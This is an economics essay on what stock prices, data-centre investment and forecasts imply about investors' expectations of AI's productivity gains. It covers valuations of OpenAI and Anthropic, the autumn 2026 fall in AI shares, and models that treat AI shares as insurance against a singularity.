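Analysts often run the calculation backwards, from the price to the profits that would justify it. The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, closed at 7,297 on 4 December, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). An investor who requires a 7% annual return and expects payouts to grow by 4% a year needs dividends and share buybacks worth about 219 index points next year. If she expects 5% growth, 146 points are enough. From the price and the payout, she can calculate only the gap between her required return $r$ and the growth rate $g$, so she needs another source for one of them.

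Dominic Wilson and Vickie Chang of Goldman Sachs instead estimated how much profit AI could plausibly bring and compared it with the rise in share prices. In their first estimate, described in Lichtenberg's *Goldman says the stock market has already priced in the AI boom* (2025), they assumed that AI would add 1.5 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth for ten years, eventually raising US output and earnings by about 15%. They put the present value of the extra profits at $8 trillion, within a plausible range of $5 trillion to $19 trillion. AI-related companies had gained over $19 trillion in value since the release of ChatGPT, so the gain had already reached the top of that range. By July 2026, the estimate had risen to $9 trillion and the gain in market value to $27 trillion, according to Goldman Sachs' *Are US Stock Market Valuations Outpacing Fundamentals?* (2026).

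A rough calculation with the constant-growth formula, separate from Goldman's, gives a similar baseline. With a discount rate $r$ of 7% and normal payout growth of 4% a year, an extra 1.5 percentage points of annual growth for ten years raises the market's value by about 14%, or $8 trillion if it was worth $60 trillion before. If the discount rate also rises during that decade by as much as Chow and colleagues' average estimate implies, the gain is only about 6%.

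Three changes could close the gap between $9 trillion and $27 trillion:

- **More growth.** In the same calculation, tripling the gain takes about 4 extra points of growth a year for ten years, with no rise in the discount rate. That would be far outside US experience.
- **A lower discount rate.** Cutting $r$ from 7% to 6% makes the original gains worth over half as much again, which is a large change but not enough.
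- **A larger part of the gains.** US workers receive a little over half of output. If owners get the rest of what AI adds in the baseline, tripling their part would require more than the entire gain.

Wilson and Chang find the last kind of change the most credible, because AI companies could earn a much larger part of total profits than an average company by selling abroad or taking profits from other businesses. But if they take profits from other American companies, those companies' shares should fall, and the $27 trillion then overstates what investors expect AI to add to the market as a whole. The $27 trillion also includes gains unrelated to AI, since the big cloud companies have other large businesses.

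A simpler Goldman calculation starts from investment. In January, Snider, a strategist at the bank, calculated that large technology companies planning to invest about $500 billion a year would need yearly profits of over $1 trillion to keep the returns their investors were used to (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Analysts expected profits of $450 billion for 2026. The result depends on investors insisting on past returns. If they accepted half those returns, the expected profits would nearly be enough.

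### What OpenAI and Anthropic would have to earn

The backwards calculation is more informative for a single company, because its own growth hardly affects the discount rate. Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, applies it to the two most valuable AI developers. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026 and Anthropic at $965 billion in May. Peterson looks for the revenue in year ten, $R_{10}$, that makes each company's future cash worth its price:

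$$P = \sum_{t=1}^{10}\frac{R_t\,m_t}{(1+r)^t} + \frac{R_{10}\,m_{10}\,(1+g)}{(r-g)(1+r)^{10}}$$

Here $m_t$ is the cash margin, the part of revenue left after all costs, taxes and investment. It rises steadily from −10% to its final level in year ten, and revenue grows at a constant rate until then. The second term applies the constant-growth formula to cash flows after year ten, with $g$ at 2%.

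| Assumptions | OpenAI's revenue in year ten | Anthropic's revenue in year ten |
|---|---|---|
| 15% discount rate, 25% final margin | $1.32 trillion | $1.47 trillion |
| 15% discount rate, 40% final margin | $0.80 trillion | $0.88 trillion |
| 10% discount rate, 25% final margin | $0.57 trillion | $0.64 trillion |
| 10% discount rate, 40% final margin | $0.35 trillion | $0.39 trillion |
| As in the first row, but with half the value after year ten | $2.17 trillion | $2.39 trillion |

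Apart from how long the profits last, the discount rate matters most among these assumptions. About three quarters of each company's value comes from cash it would earn after year ten, and nobody knows who will lead the industry by then. Doubling today's sales lowers the required revenue by only 2% to 3%, although it makes that revenue easier to reach. OpenAI's annualised revenue roughly doubled between March and November, to about $50 billion. To reach the revenue required in the first row, it would now need to grow by just under 40% a year for ten years, compared with 49% from its March level.

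The 40% margin looks optimistic. Peterson calculates a comparable figure of 34.5% for ServiceNow, an established software company, and 15.6% for the consultancy Accenture, before subtracting what they pay employees in shares. Early losses would also raise the target. If OpenAI uses up $278 billion in its first five years, as a projection reported by the *Financial Times* suggests, its requirement in the first row rises to $1.63 trillion.

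Wilson and Chang warn of a "fallacy of aggregation", in which investors price every promising company as a winner although they can't all win. Peterson's totals allow a rough test of this. If the world spends $5 trillion on AI software and services in 2036, OpenAI and Anthropic together would need to collect 56% of it in the first row and 15% in the fourth. If it spends $2 trillion, they would need 140% in the first row and 37% in the fourth. These market sizes are illustrations, not forecasts. But when Peterson's paper appeared on 8 October, investors were discussing higher valuations, of about $1.4 trillion for OpenAI and $2 trillion for Anthropic. Under the first row's assumptions, the two companies would need more than the whole $5 trillion to justify those valuations.

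### Who gets the gains

Even if AI makes the economy far more productive, the companies that sell it may not earn much. Suppose a model can do legal work worth $1,000 using $20 of computing power. A company with the only such model could charge nearly $1,000. If five companies have equally good models, competition pushes the price towards $20, and law firms keep the difference until competition makes them pass it on to their clients. The work gets done either way, so the productivity gain is the same, but shares in AI companies are worth much less in the second case.

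Peterson cites data from Vercel, a cloud platform where businesses can choose among models, that show signs of this kind of pressure. OpenAI's volume there nearly doubled between June and July 2026, but the value of that volume at published prices grew by only about 15%. Customers can also save by sending easy tasks to cheaper models, and open-weight competitors may hold prices down further.

Other companies may own something that the AI developer needs. In 2025 almost half of Anthropic's revenue came through the marketplaces of cloud companies, which kept about 16% of those sales as fees. Some of these cloud companies also rent computers to Anthropic and build rival models. Ginkgo, a biotechnology company, used its automated laboratory to run experiments proposed by OpenAI's GPT-5. The partners reported a 40% fall in the cost of making one protein, and Ginkgo now sells a product based on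 the work. Neither company has disclosed whether OpenAI receives any of the proceeds.

AI developers could capture more of the value by taking royalties on discoveries, selling advertising or owning businesses that use their models. Peterson finds public evidence of all three strategies, but not enough to estimate their value. Consulting-style services are unlikely to make up the difference, since Accenture's yearly cash flow of $10.9 billion is about 3% of what either developer would need in the first row.

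AI shares can also do well without much growth in productivity. A developer may win customers from older software companies, and a chipmaker is paid when a customer builds a data centre, whether or not anyone finds a good use for it. Wilson and Chang think the investment boom generates a substantial part of the profits that support current share prices. Nvidia's high profits are therefore evidence that other companies hope to gain from AI, but not that they already have.

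### The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026

The Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, reached a record on 6 October 2026. The PHLX Semiconductor index of chip shares then fell for eight trading days in a row, losing 15.7%. The S&P 500 fell only 1.6% between 6 and 19 October (EconoTimes, *PHLX Semiconductor Index Rises 1.6%, Still 14.4% Below Oct. 6 Close*, 2026), so investors had turned against chipmakers rather than shares in general.

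The largest one-day fall came on 5 November, two days after the midterm elections. The S&P 500 fell by 4.4%, the Nasdaq by 5.5% and Nvidia by 9.3%, according to the Associated Press's *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026). Another steep fall followed two weeks later, according to Troise and Veiga's *S&P 500 drops 3.7% as Nasdaq turns negative for 2026* (2026). On 4 December Nvidia lost a further 7.8%, and the Nasdaq closed at 24,187, about 12% below its record.

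Chip shares had fallen by about 27% from their peak by 2 December, but EconoTimes' *PHLX Semiconductor Sector Index Retains 35.9% 2026 Gain After Dec. 2 Drop* (2026) shows that they were still far above their level at the start of the year. A small change in beliefs can also cause a large fall in prices. If the required return $r$ is 7% and long-run payout growth $g$ is 4%, a 12% fall means that investors have lowered their growth forecast by 0.4 percentage points, or raised the return they require by the same amount.

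News reports gave four main reasons for the fall, and the evidence for them differs.

**Interest rates** had risen since the summer, and a half-point rise in $r$ would lower the share price in that example by a seventh. But real yields were no higher in early December than at the start of October, and Treasury yields fell on the days when shares fell most. Higher rates may have made AI shares vulnerable, but a further rise didn't cause the fall.

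Financing better explains the fall in share prices at the smaller companies that rent out computing power. They depend on borrowing, and lenders can charge them more even when Treasury yields are falling. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) reports that the cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default reached a record on 5 November. By then, CoreWeave's shares had lost at least half their value since 6 October.

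**Regulation** became a worry when the Democrats' victory made pauses in data-centre construction more likely. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that such pauses could put about 30% of the US capacity due in 2028 at risk. This worry is consistent with share prices on 5 November, when Amazon and Alphabet fell by only about 2% while chipmakers, which depend on new construction, fell much further. But the chip index fell by 12% that day, whereas losing an entire year's payout lowers a share's value by only about 3% in the constant-growth example. Investors must have expected lasting limits on construction, or had other doubts as well. The election also can't explain why chip shares had fallen so much in October, unless investors expected the result.

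**Doubts about returns** had been growing for months and were most visible on 4 December. The media reported that OpenAI's revenue had hardly changed in two months and was nearly 20% below its target for the quarter. Technology shares fell by more than 3.8%, while most others did better. However, the fall may also have reflected a report that Nvidia would miss a deadline for filing its accounts and the government's announcement that the economy had lost 6,000 jobs in November. The OpenAI figures are the most relevant to whether customers will pay for AI, but two months of flat revenue are weak evidence of what revenue will be in ten years.

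Any of these reasons could apply without investors expecting AI to do less for productivity in the long run. For example, a price war among AI developers would only shift more of the gains from developers to their customers.

### Is there a bubble?

Economists usually define a bubble as the part of a price that expected future payouts can't justify at a plausible discount rate. Investors may still pay it if they expect to resell at a higher price. The definition is hard to apply because anyone who says a share is overpriced may have underestimated its future payouts or discounted them too heavily.

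Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, propose to compare prices with estimated fundamental values, test for price growth that feeds on itself, measure hype, and check whether investment in data centres can pay for itself. They would combine these methods and apply them separately to chips, cloud services, data centres, AI developers and applications. They conclude that AI is a "real technological revolution with localized bubble dynamics". They see the most risk in highly valued private developers, application companies with thin profits and speculative data-centre projects, and less in the leading chip and cloud companies, which have more support from actual revenue.

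That conclusion is plausible, but Wang and Chen base it on a review of other people's evidence and don't run the tests they propose. Some of those tests would be unlikely to settle the matter, because explosive growth in a share price can come from a bubble or from explosive growth in sales. EconoTimes' *September Chip Sales Rise 146.8% Before Chip Index Falls 12.25%* (2026) shows how fast chip sales were growing just before the November fall. Even companies with real revenue can lose a quarter of their value in two months, as happened that autumn. Wang and Chen allow for this, warning that investors may assume that today's chip shortage and the high prices it supports will last.

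Wilson and Chang similarly distinguish a "valuation bubble", in which investors pay too much for each dollar of expected earnings, from an "earnings bubble", in which the earnings themselves won't last. As of July, prices had not risen in 2026 relative to analysts' expected earnings, so they thought a valuation bubble was less of a risk than in the late 1990s and that an earnings bubble might be growing. Suppose a chipmaker earns $10 a share and its shares sell for $200, or 20 times earnings. If $4 of the $10 comes from a construction boom that will end in three years, each share would be worth 20 times the lasting $6, plus three years of the extra $4, or about $132. That is about a third less than its price.

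## What do differences between companies' share prices reveal?

Interest rates, inflation and investors' appetite for risk affect nearly all shares, which makes it hard to see what AI is doing to the market as a whole. Much of this noise cancels out when researchers compare companies with each other. Suppose the return on company $i$'s shares over two weeks is

$$R_i = m + b\,x_i + e_i$$

Here $m$ is the part of the return common to all companies, $x_i$ is the company's exposure to AI, $b$ is the extra return that came with exposure to AI, and $e_i$ is the effect of news about that company alone. Subtracting the average return of unexposed companies from that of exposed ones removes $m$, and in large groups most of $e_i$ averages out. The remaining difference depends on $b$.

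$m$ also contains any gain from AI that all companies share. If exposed companies outperform the others by five percentage points, AI may have raised their value by 5% and done nothing for the rest. It may also have raised the two groups' values by 15% and 10%, or left the exposed companies' value unchanged and lowered the others' by 5%. Comparing companies therefore can't show how large the total gain from AI is.

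Comparing companies' share prices also doesn't fully remove the effect of interest rates. In the constant-growth formula, raising the discount rate from 7% to 7.5% lowers the value of a company growing at 5% by 20%, but lowers the value of one growing at 3% by only 11%. If companies exposed to AI are mostly fast-growing, their shares will tend to outperform others when rates fall, even without news about AI.

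### Which companies gained from ChatGPT's release

Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang (2023), in *Generative AI and Firm Values*, a paper they revised in January 2026, ranked US companies by how much of their employees' work a chatbot could speed up. They began with a database of 19,265 tasks that people do in 923 occupations. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo gave each task a score of 1 if ChatGPT could already halve the time it takes without loss of quality, 0.5 if that would require extra software, and 0 otherwise. The exposure of an occupation, $X_O$, is the average score of its tasks, and the exposure of a company is

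$$X_f = \sum_O s_{f,O}\,X_O$$

where $s_{f,O}$ is the fraction of the company's employees who work in occupation $O$, estimated from sources such as LinkedIn profiles. A company that employed equal numbers of computer programmers (0.85) and telephone line installers (0) would score 0.425. Among large companies, IBM scored highest at 0.488 and Starbucks lowest at 0.119. Mirova's *Generative AI and Firm Values*, an asset manager's summary of the paper, gives an average of 0.354 for 2,518 companies.

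Eisfeldt and colleagues then sorted the companies into five groups by exposure. In the two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, shares in the most exposed group beat those in the least exposed by 0.45% a day, or about 5% in total. The gap did not close afterwards. Schubert said in a talk for the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta (*Research Spotlight 2*, 2026) that it widened again when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023.

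This gap might only reflect technology shares doing well. On the day ChatGPT came out, Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, signalled smaller interest-rate rises, and technology shares jumped. Adjusting for five standard influences on share returns reduces the gap to 0.35% a day. In slides from 2025, Eisfeldt and colleagues report a gap of 0.38% without technology companies, but that test excludes only the information and professional-services industries. It keeps Nvidia, Broadcom and Qualcomm, which count as manufacturers and are among the 15 most exposed large companies. Comparisons within industries are more convincing because they compare one chipmaker with another, and they still show a gap of 0.23% to 0.30% a day.

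Exposure raised a company's value much more if the company had a lot of useful data of its own, and had no detectable effect if it had none. In the March 2024 version of their paper, Eisfeldt and colleagues distinguish core tasks, which are essential to a job, from supplemental ones such as taking notes. They found that exposure through core tasks raised share prices 75% more than exposure in general. In a few industries, exposure seems to have lowered companies' value. In the paper's first version, from May 2023, the more exposed real-estate companies did worse than the less exposed ones, perhaps because investors expected new competitors.

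Core tasks matter because a company may no longer need an employee whose core tasks AI can do. After ChatGPT's release, employers posted fewer jobs in exposed occupations and wages there fell slightly. Both declines were larger where the exposure came from core tasks. Analysts raised their forecasts of exposed companies' profits but not of their sales (Dessaint (2025), in *Discussion of "Generative AI and Firm Values"*). Investors therefore seem to have expected these companies to produce about the same output with fewer or cheaper workers. Needing fewer workers for the same output raises labour productivity, but paying workers less only moves income from them to shareholders.

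### Companies whose shares rise with AI use

One two-week episode is a small sample. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) instead tracks AI use every week from January 2024 to April 2026. The data come from OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to more than 400 AI models and handles about 2% of worldwide AI use. For each company, the paper estimates how strongly the share price moves with growth in AI use. Shares in the fifth of companies with the strongest link later outperformed shares in the fifth with the weakest by 0.6% a week.

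The gap between the returns on the most and least exposed shares compounds to about 37% over a year. That is far more than investors usually get for taking a risk, so it is more likely that they kept underestimating how much the most exposed companies would gain than that they required a higher return for holding risky shares. Major releases by the leading AI companies explain part of the gap, since the most exposed shares beat the least exposed by 1.7% in the five days around each release. Without release weeks, the gap was still 0.34% a week.

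Borri and colleagues also calculate which occupations are common at the companies that gain. Work that involves persuading and instructing people is positively linked with AI use, while analytical work is negatively linked. One would expect nearly the opposite from the task scores, which put mathematicians and programmers close to the top. The two studies cover different years and define exposure differently, so they don't strictly conflict. But a company that employs many analysts often sells analysis, and by 2026 AI could compete with its products as well as help its staff.

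### DeepSeek and the fall in chip shares

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model about as good at mathematics and science as OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek charged $2.19 for a million tokens (word fragments) of output, compared with $60 for the preview version of o1, and reported very low training costs. A week after the release, Nvidia's shares fell by 17% in a day. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, compares this episode with the July 2026 release of Kimi K3, a strong model from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI.

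| | DeepSeek R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| PHLX Semiconductor index | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax (Chinese AI developer) | – | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI (Chinese AI developer) | – | −35.1% |

The S&P 500 fell by the same amount both times, so an observer who watched only the index would have missed the difference. R1 suggested that good AI might need far fewer chips. Kimi K3 cost about half as much per token as one of the best American models, but it used many tokens per task and offered no comparable saving. Investors mostly sold the shares of other Chinese developers with little else to sell, while Alibaba, which also develops AI models but has large businesses besides, hardly fell. (The July figures are harder to interpret because the Iran war had flared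 up again and investors were already selling chip shares.)

A cheaper model should make large productivity gains more likely, because more companies can afford to use it. The fall in chip shares in January 2025 is therefore weak evidence that investors became pessimistic about productivity. If they reasoned consistently, shares in companies that use AI should have risen, and this is roughly what happened. *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value* (Zhao, 2025), a preliminary paper, compares US companies that mentioned generative AI in calls with investors during 2023 and 2024 with companies that did not. By 28 January, the first group had gained 1.2% relative to the second, after adjusting for standard influences on returns. The gain was larger at companies that were short of money or had secrets to protect, which benefit most from a cheap model they can run themselves. Shares in AI developers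 and their hardware suppliers, which Zhao analysed separately, had an average abnormal return of −4.6%.

Zhao values the users' gain at about $200 billion, roughly a third of what Nvidia alone lost in a day. The $200 billion measures only their gain relative to other companies, so it leaves out any benefit that all companies shared, as well as lower prices for their customers. The two figures therefore don't show that DeepSeek destroyed value overall.

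Investors may also have been wrong about demand for chips. If the price of AI halves and people use three times as much of it, spending on AI goes up. Taboga reports that use of both open and closed models grew over the next eighteen months and that demand for AI chips did not decline.

### Software shares and the Citrini essay

In February 2026 investors turned against software companies. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 February on the "SaaSpocalypse", named after software as a service, which customers rent over the internet. Investors worried about AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks, such as writing a program, with little supervision. A customer with an agent might build its own software instead of renting it. It might also employ fewer people and so need fewer subscriptions.

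Software companies' shares fell even though, judging by their workers' tasks, these companies should have been among the winners from AI. Intuit, ServiceNow and Adobe all rank among the 15 most exposed large companies in Eisfeldt and colleagues' slides. Cheaper programming cuts software companies' costs, but it also cuts the costs of their customers and new competitors. Investors evidently expected the companies to lose more in sales than they saved on staff.

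A company's share price can fall sharply even if its current sales are undamaged. If a share has a 7% discount rate and its payouts grow at 4% a year, only a quarter of its value comes from the next ten years. If investors came to expect the company's profits to disappear after that, the share would lose three quarters of its value today. A one-in-three chance of this would lower the price by 25%.

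This helps to reconcile the fall in software shares with what customers were doing. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) finds that purchased software's share of US investment had risen and that installations of commercial products were still growing. Yet in one survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had skipped at least one software purchase because it could build what it needed with coding agents. Nobody knows how much spending this replaced or how well the home-made tools work. But customers who build software more cheaply than they could buy it have become more productive, so expected productivity gains could have caused the fall in software shares.

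The Citrini essay appeared later that month. If investors believed its scenario, in which office workers lose their jobs and spending collapses, shares in retailers and lenders should have fallen along with those in software companies, and Treasury yields should have fallen as investors prepared for a recession. The ten-year yield did fall in the first two months of 2026, but that may have been because the Iran war was about to start, or because investors who sold shares bought bonds.

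Borri and colleagues' results don't support the essay. Of the industries they studied, retail had the most positive link with growth in AI use. Investors who expected AI to ruin consumers would be unlikely to have bid up retailers' shares as AI spread. The link is an average over more than two years, so it could hide a brief scare in February 2026. On balance, though, software shares seem to have fallen more because investors were judging who would profit from AI than because they expected mass unemployment.

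### AI shares as insurance

Investors usually pay less for assets that do badly in a disaster, which is one explanation for why shares earn more than bonds on average. By the same logic, they should pay more for assets that do well when they are in trouble. Chen applies this idea to AI in *Hedging the Singularity*. A sudden leap in AI could be a disaster for someone who lives mainly on her wages, even if it makes the world richer, and AI shares would pay off at the same time.

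The model uses the Euler equation for a typical household that buys shares:

$$P = E\left[\beta\left(\frac{c'}{c}\right)^{-1/\sigma}(P'+D')\right]$$

Here $c$ is the household's own consumption, $P$ and $D$ are the price and payout of a share, and the primes mark next year's values. Chen sets $\sigma$ to 0.25 and supposes that in any year there is a small chance of a "singularity", with these effects:

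1. Total consumption jumps by 50%, but the household's share of it halves. Its own consumption therefore falls by 25%.
2. An extra dollar is then worth $0.75^{-4}$, or about 3.2 times as much to the household as it would otherwise have been.
3. AI companies' share of all payouts rises from 15% to 32%. Because the total has also grown, their payouts are 3.2 times as large as before.
4. Other companies' payouts rise by only 20%.

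AI shares pay the most when the household needs money the most. With a 1% yearly chance of a singularity, AI shares cost 26.5 times their yearly payout, while other shares cost 13.3 times theirs. The first multiple is 2.0 times the second, but this falls to 1.7 if there is a 20% chance that the singularity kills everyone, because a payout has no value to a household that doesn't survive to receive it.

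The table repeats the calculation for households that lose less. The first row is Chen's, and the other two are new calculations with the same equations. In all three, investors forecast the same total growth and the same payouts from AI companies.

| Household's consumption in a singularity | AI shares, price over payout | Other shares, price over payout | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by 25% | 26.5 | 13.3 | 2.0 |
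| Stays the same | 11.8 | 9.7 | 1.2 |
| Rises by 50%, like total consumption | 9.1 | 8.8 | 1.04 |

Nearly all of the premium on AI shares disappears when the household gets its part of the gains. The prices in the first row are high because investors fear a boom, even though they see only a 1% chance of one each year. An analyst who knew only those prices might conclude instead that investors thought a boom was very likely or would be very profitable.

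The direction of this effect is more believable than its size. Chen assumes impatience of 4% a year and normal growth of 2%, so the Ramsey rule gives a safe real interest rate of about 12% before any fear of AI, while the actual ten-year real yield is under 3%. AI agents wrote most of the paper from Chen's outline, and he notes in the preface that one proposition contains an error. That proposition is about whether households would want to block AI development, so the error doesn't affect the model's prices.

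People who buy insurance expect to lose money on it in most years. If AI shares are insurance against a singularity, as Chen suggests, they should earn less than other shares on average as long as none occurs. But Borri and colleagues found that shares with a strong link to AI use earned much more. Chen could still be right if investors became more frightened between 2024 and 2026, since the price of insurance rises when people think they are more likely to need it. However, better news about AI companies' profits would explain the two years of high returns just as well.

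### What stock-market listings could show

The household in Chen's model buys listed AI shares because it can't buy into the private companies whose founders and early investors would receive much of the gain from a singularity. If it could own enough of those companies, their profits would replace its lost wages, and it would no longer pay extra for shares in listed ones.

A stock-market listing of OpenAI or Anthropic would partially test Chen's model. The model implies that existing AI shares should fall relative to other shares when a listing becomes more likely, even if investors' expectations about AI haven't changed. Investors who simply expect AI to be profitable would not have this reason to sell.

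Existing AI shares could also fall because funds sell them to make room for the new company. A fund that wants to keep 20% of its money in AI, for example, may sell Nvidia to buy OpenAI. This selling should depend on how much stock the new company offers and fade after a few weeks, whereas a loss of insurance value should last. A listing also reveals a company's accounts, which may change what investors think of the whole industry. The test would work better on chipmakers without large stakes in the private developers than on Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft, which own such stakes and whose shares might rise if a listing valued them highly.

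Futures on OpenAI and Anthropic already trade on cryptocurrency exchanges. Taboga reports that their prices fell by 5.0% and 1.8%, respectively, around the release of Kimi K3. He warns that such markets may be too thinly traded for their prices to be very informative, and they are certainly too small to insure millions of workers.

Even full listings might remove little of the premium, because founders would probably keep large stakes and people with no savings couldn't buy shares. Some of the companies that would gain most from a singularity may also not exist yet.

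## What do investment plans, forecasts and option prices add?

Share prices and bond yields don't isolate the growth that investors expect, so researchers have also used companies' spending plans, the order in which share prices and productivity have moved in the past, surveys of forecasters, and contracts that pay out only in particular years or if particular outcomes occur.

### What the spending on data centres implies

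Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle spent $381 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, and their forecasts for 2026 came to about $755 billion. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, work out how productive AI would have to be for such spending to pay. In their model, the AI sector's output is

$$Y = z^{1-\alpha}K^{\alpha}$$

where $K$ is its capital (mostly chips and data centres), $z$ is its productivity, which here also absorbs the number of people working in it, and $\alpha$ is one third. Companies build until the last data centre only just covers its wear and the return investors require. If $z$ doubles, they want twice as much capital. An economist can therefore infer the rise in productivity from the rise in capital, without knowing what return investors require.

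The five companies spent $155 billion in 2022. If that only replaced worn-out equipment, and equipment loses a quarter of its value each year, they owned $620 billion of it. Wachter and Wachter expect them to spend $2,452 billion from 2024 to 2027, although the figure for 2027 is their own estimate. About $1,400 billion of this would replace worn-out equipment, leaving $1,050 billion for expansion. The companies would then have 2.7 times as much capital as before, so their managers must believe AI has made the sector about 2.7 times as productive. The sector began at about 3% of US output, so growth on that scale adds about 5% to GDP.

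Wachter and Wachter then suppose that in each of 2028 and 2029 there is a 50% chance of another boom of the same size the following year.

| Scenario | Further booms | Assumed probability | AI sector's part of output | Extra GDP by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | None | 25% | 8% | 5% |
| Transformative | One | 50% | 19% | 20% |
| Singularity | Two | 25% | 39% | 58% |

The average of these outcomes is 26% of extra GDP. But Wachter and Wachter chose 50% to represent the greatest possible uncertainty, without basing it on data. With a yearly chance of 10%, the average would be 8.5%. The two larger figures also assume that companies have finished building, which they could hardly do by 2030 if a boom arrived that year.

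So only the 5% comes from the investment data, and it depends on $\alpha$, capital's share of output. One third is normal for the whole economy, but data centres employ few people, so the share may be higher in the AI sector. If it is two thirds, the same equations give about 2.5% of extra GDP. On the other hand, the model leaves out any gains to customers beyond what they pay for AI.

There is also little sign of the boom in national productivity so far. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge that AI's effect on productivity is small and attribute the recent pickup to causes that predate generative AI.

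### Interest rates in the same model

The abstract of Wachter and Wachter's paper gives a rise of about half a percentage point in the risk-free rate and about three points in the equity premium, the extra return investors expect from shares. The larger figure applies only to a distant limit in which AI has become the entire economy. These are the model's results for investors with moderate risk aversion:

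| Economy | Risk-free real rate | Equity premium |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 3.63% | 0.39% |
| Moderate | 3.81% | 0.42% |
| Transformative | 4.00% | 0.55% |
| Singularity | 4.18% | 1.00% |
| AI is the whole economy | 4.16% | 3.53% |

In every row with AI, investors see a 4% chance of a new boom each year. The premium rises because shares pay most in a boom, when everybody is rich and an extra dollar is worth little. Chen reaches the opposite conclusion for AI shares, because the typical household in his model loses from a boom.

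In the moderate scenario the risk-free rate rises by only 0.18 points, which would be almost impossible to distinguish from other movements in Treasury yields in 2026. Wachter and Wachter add that faster growth would make government debt safer. If AI raised growth by two points a year, they think the added safety could offset 0.2 to 0.4 points of the rise in US yields.

### Might the companies be investing to defend themselves?

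The model assumes that companies invest because AI makes capital more productive, but they may also invest to avoid losing existing business. Suppose a cloud company can build $100 billion of data centres. At a required return of 15% and annual depreciation of 25%, the data centres must bring in $40 billion a year after running costs. New customers would bring in only $20 billion, but without the data centres the company would lose another $20 billion a year to a rival. It should build, but the business it keeps from the rival is not a national gain. An economist who inferred the national gain from the spending would therefore get twice the true figure.

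Wang and Chen describe the cloud companies' spending as partly defensive in this sense, since a company that stops building may lose business customers and partnerships with AI developers. Wachter and Wachter consider a similar objection, that companies in a winner-take-all race invest more in total than the market can support. In response, they repeat the calculation for each company and get productivity gains ranging from 2.0 times for Amazon to 6.1 times for Oracle. This only weakly answers the objection, because all five companies may be counting on the same customers.

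Other omissions make the estimate too low. It leaves out companies such as xAI and CoreWeave, and companies with market power may hold back investment to keep prices up. In slides from May 2026, Wachter and Wachter also calculate that the productivity gain would be 3.4 to 5.0 times if the expansion came at the end of the period, which is closer to what the companies are doing, instead of at the beginning. But they call their estimate an upper bound if managers are too optimistic. It also seems to be an upper bound if companies are spending defensively, so the 5% is better read as what they need to justify their spending than as evidence of what they know.

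### Share prices that move before productivity

If investors hear about a technology before companies put it to use, share prices should rise years before productivity does. In 2006 the economists Paul Beaudry and Franck Portier looked for this pattern in US data from 1948 to 2000. They treated changes in total factor productivity (TFP) and share prices (SP) as the combined effect of two kinds of surprise:

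$$\begin{pmatrix}\Delta \text{TFP}_t\\ \Delta \text{SP}_t\end{pmatrix}=\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\Gamma_k\begin{pmatrix}\varepsilon_{1,t-k}\\ \varepsilon_{2,t-k}\end{pmatrix}$$

Each $\Gamma_k$ holds four numbers, the effects of the two surprises on the two variables $k$ quarters later. Beaudry and Portier couldn't separate the surprises using the data alone, so they had to add an assumption, and they tried two. They first looked for a surprise that moves share prices but not productivity in the same quarter, and then for the surprise that causes all permanent changes in productivity. The two surprises they found this way were almost identical, which suggests that investors had learned of lasting productivity gains well before those gains arrived.

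Critics have challenged both the method and the results. Barsky and Sims used another method in 2011 and found that good news about productivity at first lowers investment and hours worked, whereas Beaudry and Portier had found a boom. Kurmann and Mertens showed in 2014 that the larger versions of Beaudry and Portier's model have no unique solution. A lower discount rate might also raise share prices and encourage companies to do more research. Productivity would then rise a few years later even though investors had received no news about technology.

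In 2013 Kurmann and Otrok linked news about productivity to the slope of the yield curve, the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates. After good news, inflation fell and the Federal Reserve cut short-term rates, while long-term yields moved less, so the gap widened. Between August and mid-October 2026 the gap between two-year and ten-year yields narrowed instead, though the oil shock and the Fed's rate rise could easily have hidden the pattern they found. Cascaldi-Garcia also found in 2017 that their result became much weaker after the productivity data were revised, although Kurmann and Otrok defended it in a reply.

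These methods need decades of data because the productivity gains come years after the news. Only 16 quarters of data exist from ChatGPT's release to the third quarter of 2026. A two-variable model with four quarters of lags would have 12 usable observations to estimate nine coefficients in each equation. Researchers could estimate the model on older data and apply it to recent share prices, but they would have to assume investors judge AI about as well as they judged earlier technologies.

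### What forecasters expect

The Philadelphia Fed's *First Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026) is the latest in the series to ask about growth over ten years. The median forecast for annual growth in output per hour was 1.8%, up from 1.6% in the first quarter of 2025. The forecast for GDP growth stayed at 2.1%, so the forecasters apparently expected hours worked to grow more slowly than they had a year before. In the Philadelphia Fed's *Third Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026), the forecasts for GDP growth were between 2.1% and 2.4% for each year from 2026 to 2029. These figures don't suggest that the forecasters expect AI to transform the economy this decade.

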